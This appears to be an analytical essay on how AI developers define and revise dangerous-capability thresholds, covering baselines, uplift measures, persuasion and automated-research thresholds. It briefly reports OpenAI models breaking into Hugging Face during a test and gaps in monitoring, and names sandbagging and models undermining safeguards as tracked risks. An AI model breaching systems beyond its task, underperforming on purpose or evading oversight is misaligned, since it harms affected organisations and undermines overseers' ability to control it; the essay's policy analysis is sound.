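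Companies often use a baseline from a fixed year instead. One of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability closely is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the way described, including at the same scale or cost, with existing tools and without frontier AI. OpenAI gives the tools available as of 2021 as an example. It uses 2021 again in its lower threshold for biology, but 2024 in its thresholds for automated AI research. Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was revising its framework.

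The choice of year can decide the result. Suppose a certain kind of attacker had a 1% chance of success with the tools of 2021, has a 2.5% chance with today's tools, and would have a 3% chance with a new model.

| Baseline | Chance without the new model | Chance with it | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | 3% | 3 times | 2 percentage points |
| Tools available now | 2.5% | 3% | 1.2 times | 0.5 percentage points |

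A company that treated any doubling as dangerous would restrict this model under the first baseline and release it under the second, even if the model gave the same answers on the same tests.

The present-day baseline is the right one for predicting what a single release will change, because withholding the model would leave the attacker's chance at 2.5%, not return it to 1%. But when developers repeat the comparison with every release, they can miss a large cumulative increase. If each new model multiplies the chance by 1.2 and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, six releases will triple it, though no single release will come near doubling it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the frameworks of twelve companies, finds that several measured risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could let the whole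 industry weaken its standards over time.

A fixed baseline reveals this gradual increase, but it includes risks that the company can no longer prevent. It also becomes harder to use over time, because testers have to reconstruct what people could do with old tools, and trial volunteers may have learned a lot from newer ones.

It also matters whether anyone can withdraw the existing tools. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but NIST notes that developers have very limited ways to recall one whose parameters are widely available for download. The case for including downloadable models in the present-day baseline is good, since attackers will keep them. The case is weaker for a rival's online service, which the rival could still restrict. An assessor could report the increase over both baselines, so readers can separate the effect of one release from the accumulated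 effect of many.

### Ratios and differences

Even with an agreed baseline, there is more than one way to express uplift. Suppose a model has these effects on a novice and an expert:

| | Without the model | With the model | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 times | 0.9 percentage points |
| Expert | 20% | 30% | 1.5 times | 10 percentage points |

The model gives the novice a much larger relative increase but the expert a much larger absolute one. A threshold of a doubling would therefore cover only the novice, while a threshold of a five-percentage-point rise would cover only the expert.

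Total harm also depends on how many people try, so neither column gives it. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts tried, the model would add about nine successful attacks by novices and five by experts. At these rates, novices account for more of the added attacks when they outnumber experts by more than about eleven to one. For this sort of reason, NIST asks assessors to consider the number of malicious actors and their motives. The calculation leaves out that experts might do more damage per attack and that the model might encourage people to try who otherwise wouldn't have, either of which could change the answer.

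One practical advantage of ratios is that they can be the same for groups with very different abilities. Suppose an attack takes three steps, and the chance of completing it is the product of the chances for each step. A model raises the chance of completing the first step from 20% to 80% and doesn't affect the others. For a group with poor facilities, with chances of 5% and 10% on the other steps, the overall chance rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. For a group with a good laboratory, with chances of 90% and 50%, it rises from 9% to 36%. The ratio is four in both cases, but the increase is 0.3 percentage points for the first group and 27 for the second.

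Testers who can safely study only the first step could therefore estimate the ratio for the whole attack. To estimate the difference, they would also need to know the attacker's chances on the steps they couldn't test. The ratio estimate is valid only if the model doesn't affect the attacker's chances on the other steps and none of those steps is impossible.

The difference is usually the better guide to how much protection a model needs, once the assessor has accounted for the number of attackers and the damage each could do. A tenfold increase in a tiny chance may matter less than a 50% increase in a large one. But estimates of the difference depend more on guesses about the world outside the test.

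### Facts and values in the word "dangerous"

Which harms matter, and how large an increase in them to accept, are value judgments. NIST's guidance covers sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented, as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe" harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's ability to produce abusive images could therefore count as dangerous under NIST's guidance but fall outside OpenAI's framework, even if both organisations agreed on every fact about the model.

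Philosophers call concepts such as courage and kindness "thick" because they both describe and evaluate. Calling someone courageous, for example, describes their behavior and praises it. Concepts such as good and right are "thin" because they evaluate with little description. "Dangerous" seems to be a thick concept when people apply it to AI capabilities. It describes a change in what attackers can do and implies that the possible results are bad enough to call for precautions.

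Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, studies what happens when scientists use such concepts in their findings. She calls a hypothesis a mixed claim if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

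One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Researchers can test this claim, but they must first decide whether well-being consists of pleasant feelings, satisfaction with life or good functioning.

Alexandrova's definition of mixed claims applies easily to AI, although she doesn't discuss it. "Graduates with the model complete these laboratory tasks twice as often" is an ordinary empirical claim, but "Access to the model gives graduates dangerous capabilities" is mixed, because someone has to judge which outcomes are harmful and how much help is too much.

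She separates mixed claims from other ways values enter science, including judgements about how much evidence to require. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Acting on that uncertainty involves a value judgement about how bad a mistake would be. This judgement is separate from the one in the definition, because it would remain even if everyone agreed on what "Critical" meant.

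### Whether a mixed concept can be scientific

The philosopher Ernest Nagel offered a way to use a word like "dangerous" in a scientific report without making a value judgement. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he distinguished appraising, in which a scientist endorses a standard and judges whether something meets it, from estimating, in which the scientist judges only how far something has the features that the standard lists. As Alexandrova reads him, scientists should estimate and leave the appraising to others, which they could do by making their claims conditional. A tester might report that *if* a model is dangerous when it doubles novices' success, *then* this model is dangerous, without being committed to the "if" part.

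Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose what goes after the "if", and she considers three ways of keeping that choice out of science. Scientists could adopt the community's own definition, but communities disagree, and any way of settling the disagreement involves values. They could test every definition, but there are too many, and drawing up a shortlist is also a value judgement. Or they could leave the value judgements to philosophers or elected officials. She objects to this last option because value judgements recur throughout the research, down to small practical decisions, and scientists often have knowledge relevant to them. For instance, developmental psychologists came to see attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they had studied orphans in institutions.

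Alexandrova's point about recurring judgements applies well to capability testing. Even after a regulator has defined danger as a doubling of novices' success, testers have to decide which stand-in tasks resemble the harm closely enough, how long to give the volunteers and whether a partly successful attempt counts. Virologists and security specialists are well placed to help with these decisions. In AI, though, many of the relevant experts work for the company that wants to release the model, which is a reason to give them less authority over the definition than Alexandrova gives scientists. A defender of Nagel could also say that conditional reports are useful even if they don't remove every value judgement, because they let readers with a different standard reuse the results.

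Alexandrova's own answer is that mixed claims can be objective if scientists handle the values properly. She identifies two dangers. One is imposition, in which scientists build in values that the people affected have good reason to reject. The other is inattention, in which they don't notice that they have made a value judgement at all. She proposes three rules:

1. Make the value judgements in methods and measures explicit.
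2. Check whether the finding stays the same when the value judgements change.
3. If it doesn't, consult the people concerned, including those whom the results will affect.

Stelling and colleagues found that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

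Testers could apply the second rule straight away. Under a rule that a doubling is dangerous, the verdict on the model in the first table depends on the baseline, because the attacker's 3% chance of success is three times the 2021 figure but only 1.2 times the present one. If the model had raised that chance to 30%, it would have been 30 times the 2021 figure and 12 times the present one, and people who disagreed about baselines could still have agreed on the verdict.

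The third rule is the hardest to follow. Alexandrova suggests that researchers, policymakers and a representative sample of the public discuss the definitions together and try to agree on one. She cites Britain's Office for National Statistics, which between 2010 and 2012 published possible measures of national well-being and asked the public whether anything was missing. She admits that such exercises are expensive and may not work. A pandemic could affect almost anyone, so the relevant public would be very large. Experts also can't openly discuss some of the details that make one threat more credible than another. But the public can still discuss part of the task, because people don't need to know how to make a pathogen to have a view on how much extra risk they would accept for faster medical research.

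In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova writes that the field's legitimacy depends on making value judgements openly, with the relevant people included, rather than on getting well-being "right". This applies only partly to dangerous capabilities. An open process can give people reason to accept a definition of danger, but it can't make a forecast accurate, and the public could agree on a threshold that gives no warning of an attack.

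### When the same skill helps defenders

Defensive uses make it hard to define which capabilities are dangerous. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can exploit it or fix it, and the search may be the same either way. Musheno cites the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government competition in which AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the company used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

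One option is to call a capability dangerous only if it helps attackers more than defenders. Suppose attackers succeed against 10% of the organisations they target, and a new model raises this to 20%. Four-fifths of the organisations then use the same model to fix their systems, which reduces the attackers' success rate against them to 5%. The other fifth can't make the fixes and remain at 20%. The average is now 8%, below the original 10%, so by this definition the capability isn't dangerous. But the risk has doubled for the organisations that couldn't make the fixes, which might include small hospitals or local governments. Whether the other organisations' gains make up for that is a value judgement, which the average conceals. The average also leaves out the period before anyone had made the fixes, when every organisation faced the higher risk.

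The other option is to define danger by what attackers gain and to consider the benefits separately. NIST comes close to this. Its assessors count existing defences when they estimate the risk, since a well-defended target is harder to harm. A model's expected benefits are considered later, in deciding how much risk to tolerate. This approach seems better because testers can judge whether a capability is dangerous without first predicting how quickly millions of organisations will update their software. But many valuable capabilities will then count as dangerous, so the label alone can't justify withholding a model from everyone.

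OpenAI's release of Astra followed this pattern. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the company's Critical threshold and announced a broad release with stronger protections. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cybersecurity capabilities. Such restrictions can give defenders a head start, which helps most where they can act quickly. A software company may be able to distribute a fix within days of learning about a flaw, but a laboratory that learns of a possible new pathogen still has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine.

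## How developers choose and word the capabilities they watch for

Developers writing a safety framework have to reduce these judgements about actors, baselines and harms to a short list of capabilities, each defined in a sentence or two. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including the chip designer NVIDIA and the South Korean internet company Naver. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic describe broadly similar steps for turning a general worry into a written threshold.

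### From a list of harms to a threshold

Drafting starts with a list of possible harms. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company says it considers a wide range of risks, using its own risk lists, its staff's expertise and outside research, and then picks the areas where severe harm seems most likely. It settled on four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the industry shortens to CBRN
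- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- machine-learning research, together with misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions

Developers also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing capabilities, and Google DeepMind cites both OpenAI and Anthropic. Because the companies didn't draw up their lists independently, the similarity of the lists is weak evidence that each list is right.

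Developers next write a threat model for each harm. OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages: ideation (choosing an agent), acquisition (getting hold of it), magnification (producing enough of it), formulation (turning it into a usable form) and release (spreading it). OpenAI's testers then write questions for each stage, including some about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong.

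The drafters then look for the bottleneck that a model might remove. Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each Critical Capability Level as the "minimal set of capabilities" a model would need to cause that harm. Anthropic considers scarce human expertise the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons, so a model crosses its threshold for these weapons if it can substitute for that expertise. The test is whether the model would let a team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes do work that otherwise requires one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

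This kind of threshold works only if its drafters picked the right bottleneck. If the hardest part were actually manufacturing, a model that solved that problem could remain below the threshold.

Finally, the drafters choose the wording and decide how many levels to have. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models at the High level, and during development as well for those at the Critical level. It previously had low and medium levels too, but removed them because they did not affect how it ran the tests.

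In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels below its critical ones. For CBRN weapons, the lower level covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind separates its CBRN levels by the size of the harm, whereas OpenAI separates High from Critical mainly by whether the threat is new. Under OpenAI's general definitions, a model that helped many more people carry out a familiar kind of attack would likely count as High, regardless of how many people died.

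### Who decides, and what they publish

At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models. It also recommends safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership can reject those recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI says it takes advice, where appropriate, from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government.

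At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Google DeepMind reviews its framework at least once a year and sends updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name. At all three companies, outsiders may advise on the wording but company bodies approve it.

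Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, doubts that the formal structure matters much at OpenAI. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he advises readers to assume that the company will do whatever its leadership wants. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

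All three companies publish their thresholds. Anthropic also publishes a change log and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. The report must include Anthropic's criteria for choosing threat models, the threat models themselves and the evidence about each model. Anthropic can remove material for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but must disclose that it has done so. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Anthropic must bring in an outside reviewer if the report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important.

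OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for major releases, with some redactions. In its framework, it summarises the risk behind each threshold in a few sentences. Readers don't see rejected drafts or the estimates behind a word such as "meaningful", so they can't easily tell whether a company chose a phrase because it fits the danger or because the company's next model would stay below the threshold.

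### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 is unusually explicit about how a capability gets onto the list. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
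3. **Severe:** the harm would reach OpenAI's bar of thousands of casualties or a comparable economic loss.
4. **Net new:** the harm would not be possible in that form without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent or repair it after the triggering event.

Three Tracked Categories met the criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tests for these before every release the framework covers and prepares safeguards for models that cross a threshold.

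OpenAI also created five Research Categories for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all the criteria. One covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and another covers sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on tests. The other three concern models acting on their own: carrying out long sequences of actions without direction, copying and sustaining themselves, and undermining their safeguards. OpenAI commits to developing threat models and tests for these categories, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible.

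The lower status still has some practical effect. If a model shows long-range autonomy and has also reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category, OpenAI lists requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment as a "potential" response. That wording makes it a weaker commitment than the rules for the Tracked Categories.

### Should a capability have to be measurable?

In Adcock and Collier's four-level scheme, researchers define a concept and then build an instrument to measure it. OpenAI's measurability criterion partly reverses this order, because the likelihood of finding a good test for a danger helps determine whether the definition includes it.

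Two changes in the 2025 version show the effect. OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, which it now tracks, and two Research Categories. Its main reason was that self-improvement poses a distinct risk, but it added that the tests for self-improvement differ from those for the other two. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities out of the tracked group. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. It also noted that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, but a lack of adequate public tests does not show that the danger is small.

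The criterion makes practical sense because a threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it. Without a test, a company has to apply expensive precautions to every model, apply them to none, or rely on the opinion of whoever is in charge. A test also gives outsiders something to check. A category that nobody can test may reassure the public without changing what the company does. OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", which Stein-Perlman says never made sense and which OpenAI ignored.

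The case against the criterion is that a danger can be serious but hard to measure. Suppose testers have a good test for a capability with a 1% chance of leading to a catastrophe, but no test for another with a 5% chance of leading to an equally bad one. Under OpenAI's rule, the company would track the less risky capability and only research the other.

The rule may also help keep untracked capabilities hard to measure. Testers examine tracked capabilities at every major release, which gives them practice and data for improving their tests. OpenAI decides separately how much to spend on the Research Categories, which it doesn't track.

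Another objection is that a strict reading would exclude some of the Tracked Categories too. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a real biological weapon, and OpenAI says its automated tests measure "proxies" for the thresholds. Someone has to judge whether the proxies track the harm closely enough. Without a stated standard for that judgement, the company could be more lenient towards dangers it already knows how to study.

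Much of the disagreement arises because OpenAI uses measurability to decide both which capabilities to watch and what should trigger precautions. Measurability is a reasonable requirement for an automatic trigger, but it is harder to justify as a condition for watching a capability closely, since a company can also use expert judgement, incident reports and signs of misuse.

Anthropic separates the two decisions more clearly. Its threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that field is "more tractable to assess". The definition is therefore wider than the test, and readers of the policy can see this. This approach also has a drawback, because testing only AI research may give no warning of a model that transforms weapons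 research but not AI research.

Google DeepMind also uses evidence other than tests of the model. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI development, it may look at how fast its own research is progressing. It thinks this is reasonable because it doesn't expect other groups to put much more effort into such research than it does. It can't use this method for biological weapons, where it has to estimate what determined attackers might achieve.

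### One danger in three wordings

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each have a threshold for models that help people with limited means or training make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and Anthropic's policy from July 2026.

| | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Anthropic, non-novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
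| Who gets help | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds |
| How much help | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | The model can "significantly help" |
| Result | They can create known biological or chemical threats | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | They create or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
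| Baseline | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No generative AI | Not stated |

The wordings cover different people. OpenAI and Anthropic define the actor by knowledge, and Google DeepMind by resources. OpenAI would count a rich amateur as a novice, but that person may have too much money to fall within Google DeepMind's threshold. A trained virologist with little money could fall within Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's High level. OpenAI also requires the novice's background to be "relevant", so a computer science graduate might count for Anthropic but not for OpenAI.

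The thresholds also differ in which stages of an attack the model must help with. A model that helps novices make a known pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's, which mentions deployment. Google DeepMind's threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, so it could apply to a model that helped someone build a radiological device. OpenAI puts that danger under its Research Categories.

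Google DeepMind's phrase about expected harm could mean that the expected total has to be severe, or only that the model has to make severe attacks more likely. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack, a model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%, and a successful attack kills 20,000 people on average. The model adds 0.2 successful attacks a year, or 4,000 expected deaths. If only ten groups try, it adds 400. Using OpenAI's figure of thousands of deaths for severe harm, the model crosses the threshold under the first reading only if 100 groups try, but under the second reading it crosses in both cases.

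As Stein-Perlman points out, OpenAI's wording also doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them to create a weapon. Among 10,000 novices with access to the model, that is the difference between one person and 10,000. He also criticises the High threshold for cybersecurity because it refers to "automating" attacks. A model might make human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work, in which case it might not meet the threshold.

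In August 2026, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its safety rules that may replace the current wording. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* linked the decision to the company's models approaching or reaching the critical levels. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one, covering safeguards throughout training as well as at release. OpenAI was still using the April 2025 thresholds when it classified its Astra model in September.

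### Persuasion

Shevlane and colleagues included persuasion in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed it among the risks to track. The framework's Critical level for persuasion described content persuasive enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their interests, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

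OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks didn't fit its criteria, which require a specific definition of severe harm, and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would deal with persuasion risks through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

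Five months later, Google DeepMind did the opposite. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework to counter manipulation* (2025) reported on 22 September that the company had added a critical level for harmful manipulation because advanced models might change people's beliefs and behaviour at scale in high-stakes situations. Google had tested its models for persuasion since 2023, well before the company set a threshold.

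Google DeepMind's current threshold describes a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in particular high-stakes contexts. The change must also be reasonably likely to cause additional harm at a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory and the research "nascent", and warns that it may change the definition substantially.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both see a role for society in dealing with persuasion, but they draw different conclusions from it. Google DeepMind notes that social defences are possible and that the harm would develop relatively slowly. It uses these points to argue against very costly security for such models, but it still has a threshold for the capability. Under OpenAI's criteria, slow and repairable harm is a reason not to track a capability at all. The companies could therefore agree about what a model can do to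 people's beliefs and still disagree about whether their frameworks should call it a dangerous capability.

Mowshowitz finds OpenAI's argument unconvincing. He accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level. He also says a company should track risks long before they become problems, since that is the purpose of a preparedness framework. Stein-Perlman thinks OpenAI was right to drop the persuasion category. He is somewhat worried about manipulation and deception, but less so about models changing people's views, which was OpenAI's focus.

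Part of this disagreement comes from the word "persuasion", which covers several dangers. A campaign that shifts millions of voters by a few percentage points might do great political damage without causing deaths or financial losses that anyone could count. A model that tricks one employee into handing over a password could contribute directly to a cyberattack. OpenAI still covers some of this second danger under other names. Its description of long-range autonomy includes "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access), and its category for undermining safeguards includes deception.

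OpenAI's decision is easier to defend for ordinary political messaging than for the extreme abilities in its 2023 threshold. A model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests could plausibly cause harm on the scale OpenAI calls severe. Models being far from that level in 2025 wouldn't justify the decision, because OpenAI's Critical thresholds for biology and cybersecurity also described abilities its models didn't yet have.

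OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. The other three each have three capability tiers, but manipulation has none. OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The framework also sets a much lower bar for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently.

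### Risks outside the lists

Companies do some work on risks that their frameworks leave out. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below its severity line, and Anthropic has a usage policy and a team that researches effects on society. Google DeepMind says it is still looking for other areas where severe risks might arise. But a risk handled outside the framework usually has no capability threshold, so the company has not stated a point at which it would have to strengthen its protections.

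OpenAI's criteria for severity, speed and measurability tend to exclude harms that build up over years, spread thinly across a population or can't be clearly measured in deaths or money lost. Gradual loss of trust in elections could fail all three criteria. Each company may also reasonably consider such a problem too broad for it to solve, leaving nobody responsible for it.

The December 2025 review by Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined how well companies look for risks. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The reviewers calculated that a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score only 52%.

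Among other gaps, the reviewers found that nearly every company lacked a systematic search for unknown risks. They scored published frameworks, so a company that does more than it writes down will look worse than it is. The percentages also depend on which criteria they chose and how they weighted them. Still, the finding about unknown risks matters for the definitions, because carefully wording and testing the listed capabilities won't reveal a danger that nobody thought to list.

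Drafters can also list the right capability but overlook the setting in which it causes harm. For models at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's April 2025 framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use. But its models were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later said that its monitoring had focused on internal use and the largest training runs and hadn't covered every run in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

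## What happens to a definition when a model comes near it

Companies usually write a capability threshold while their models are well below it. Almost any wording would then lead to the same conclusion, so nobody has to decide what a word like "dramatic" or "hardened" means. When a model gets close, small differences in wording can determine whether the company has to act. This happened in 2026 with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

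### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic has described this capability in six ways since 2023.

| Date | A model crosses the threshold if... |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | having it would be a "massive boost" to a malicious AI development programme (an early guess) |
| October 2024 | it can do all the work of an entry-level researcher, or it dramatically accelerates AI progress |
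| March 2025 | the same, but with a separate level for each half |
| February 2026 | it could compress two years of AI progress into one |
| April 2026 | it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff, or automated research doubles the rate of progress compared with a world without AI's help |
| July 2026 | the same, but progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped |

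The first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which Anthropic based on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic (2023) acknowledged that the higher AI levels describe systems nobody has built, whereas the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist. The company expected its guess about AI research to change.

In October 2024 Anthropic turned the guess into a threshold. A model could reach it either by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely or by causing a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling". This is growth in effective compute, a measure that treats better training methods as extra computing power. A method that gets the same result from a third of the computing power counts as a threefold increase. Testers could use a simpler check to rule out both, which was whether the model failed to do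 a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

The two halves of the definition describe different situations, since a company could automate its junior posts without greatly speeding up AI progress as a whole. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) therefore separated them. Automating the work of entry-level researchers became AI R&D-4, which required security against criminals and other non-state thieves, while dramatic acceleration of AI progress became AI R&D-5, which required security against governments. Both also required a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals.

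On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the criterion about entry-level researchers and kept only the one about acceleration, which it describes as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

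### What doubling the rate of progress means

Readers pointed out that the new phrase could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified the rate of progress and gave an example. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold. Two normal years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so at double the rate, it grows 81-fold in one year.

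If effective compute normally grows *g*-fold in a year, doubling the rate of progress means *g*²-fold growth in a year, because growth of this kind multiplies. Doubling the rate of a 9-fold year therefore gives 81-fold growth. An 18-fold year would be only about 1.3 times as fast as a 9-fold one.

The March 2025 policy contains the same calculation with different numbers, which is good evidence that Anthropic meant the rate of progress long before anyone asked. The company estimated that computing power had grown 4.2-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, that better algorithms had added a factor of 2.8, and that improvements made after the main training had added a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year, or 1,225-fold over two years, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000.

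### A close call in April 2026

Anthropic soon had to apply the April wording to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. It asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them compared with using no AI, and the average answer was about four times. If the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, those answers would have put the model over it.

Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

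The rest of the evidence was less clear:

- **Research tasks.** The model beat Anthropic's thresholds for top human performance on its automated research tasks. The tasks had been useful because failing them showed that a model was below the threshold. Passing them didn't show that it was above.
- **Rate of improvement.** On an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had begun to improve between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts divided the timeline. The company attributed this to human research, mainly after interviewing the people involved, and said it could not share the details publicly.
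- **Staff opinion.** One of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher. Another four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". It reached this conclusion mainly because staff had used the model every day and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company described the conclusion as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer and acknowledged that the basis for it was hard to show to outsiders.

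METR (2026) raised similar concerns in an outside review of an earlier assessment, Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

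### The July revision

In its April assessment, Anthropic reasoned that if AI progress as a whole was not speeding up, then AI could not be speeding it up. This shortcut would fail if human research were slowing down and AI were making up the difference.

Suppose effective compute has never grown faster than 9-fold a year without AI's help, and would now grow only 3-fold a year without it, but still grows 9-fold with it. Two years of 3-fold growth equal one year of 9-fold growth, so AI has doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. This meets the numerical condition in the April wording, even though the overall trend shows no noticeable change.

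Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) places this case below the threshold. To reach the threshold, progress must now also be double the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, which means 81-fold growth in the example. Anthropic added this condition because it wants to catch the start of a runaway process in which AI progress keeps accelerating, and a steady trend might stay steady. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

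The revision makes the definition easier to measure, since overall progress is easier to track than AI's share of it. It is less clear that the revised definition fits the danger. The recommended precautions include preventing theft of the model and misuse by insiders, and a model that could triple a rival programme's pace would be just as valuable to a thief if a slowdown in its owner's other research held back overall progress.

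### What the 26% estimate shows

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The estimate suggests that Claude was far from replacing the whole research staff, which is one way to cross the threshold, but that its role was growing very quickly. It is weak evidence about the other way, which depends on the rate of progress, because it measures only Claude's share of the work. If Claude had finished its 26% instantly and people had done the rest at their usual speed, the same work would have taken 74% as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be smaller, because Claude's work also takes time and computing power, or larger, because Claude helps with work that people lead.

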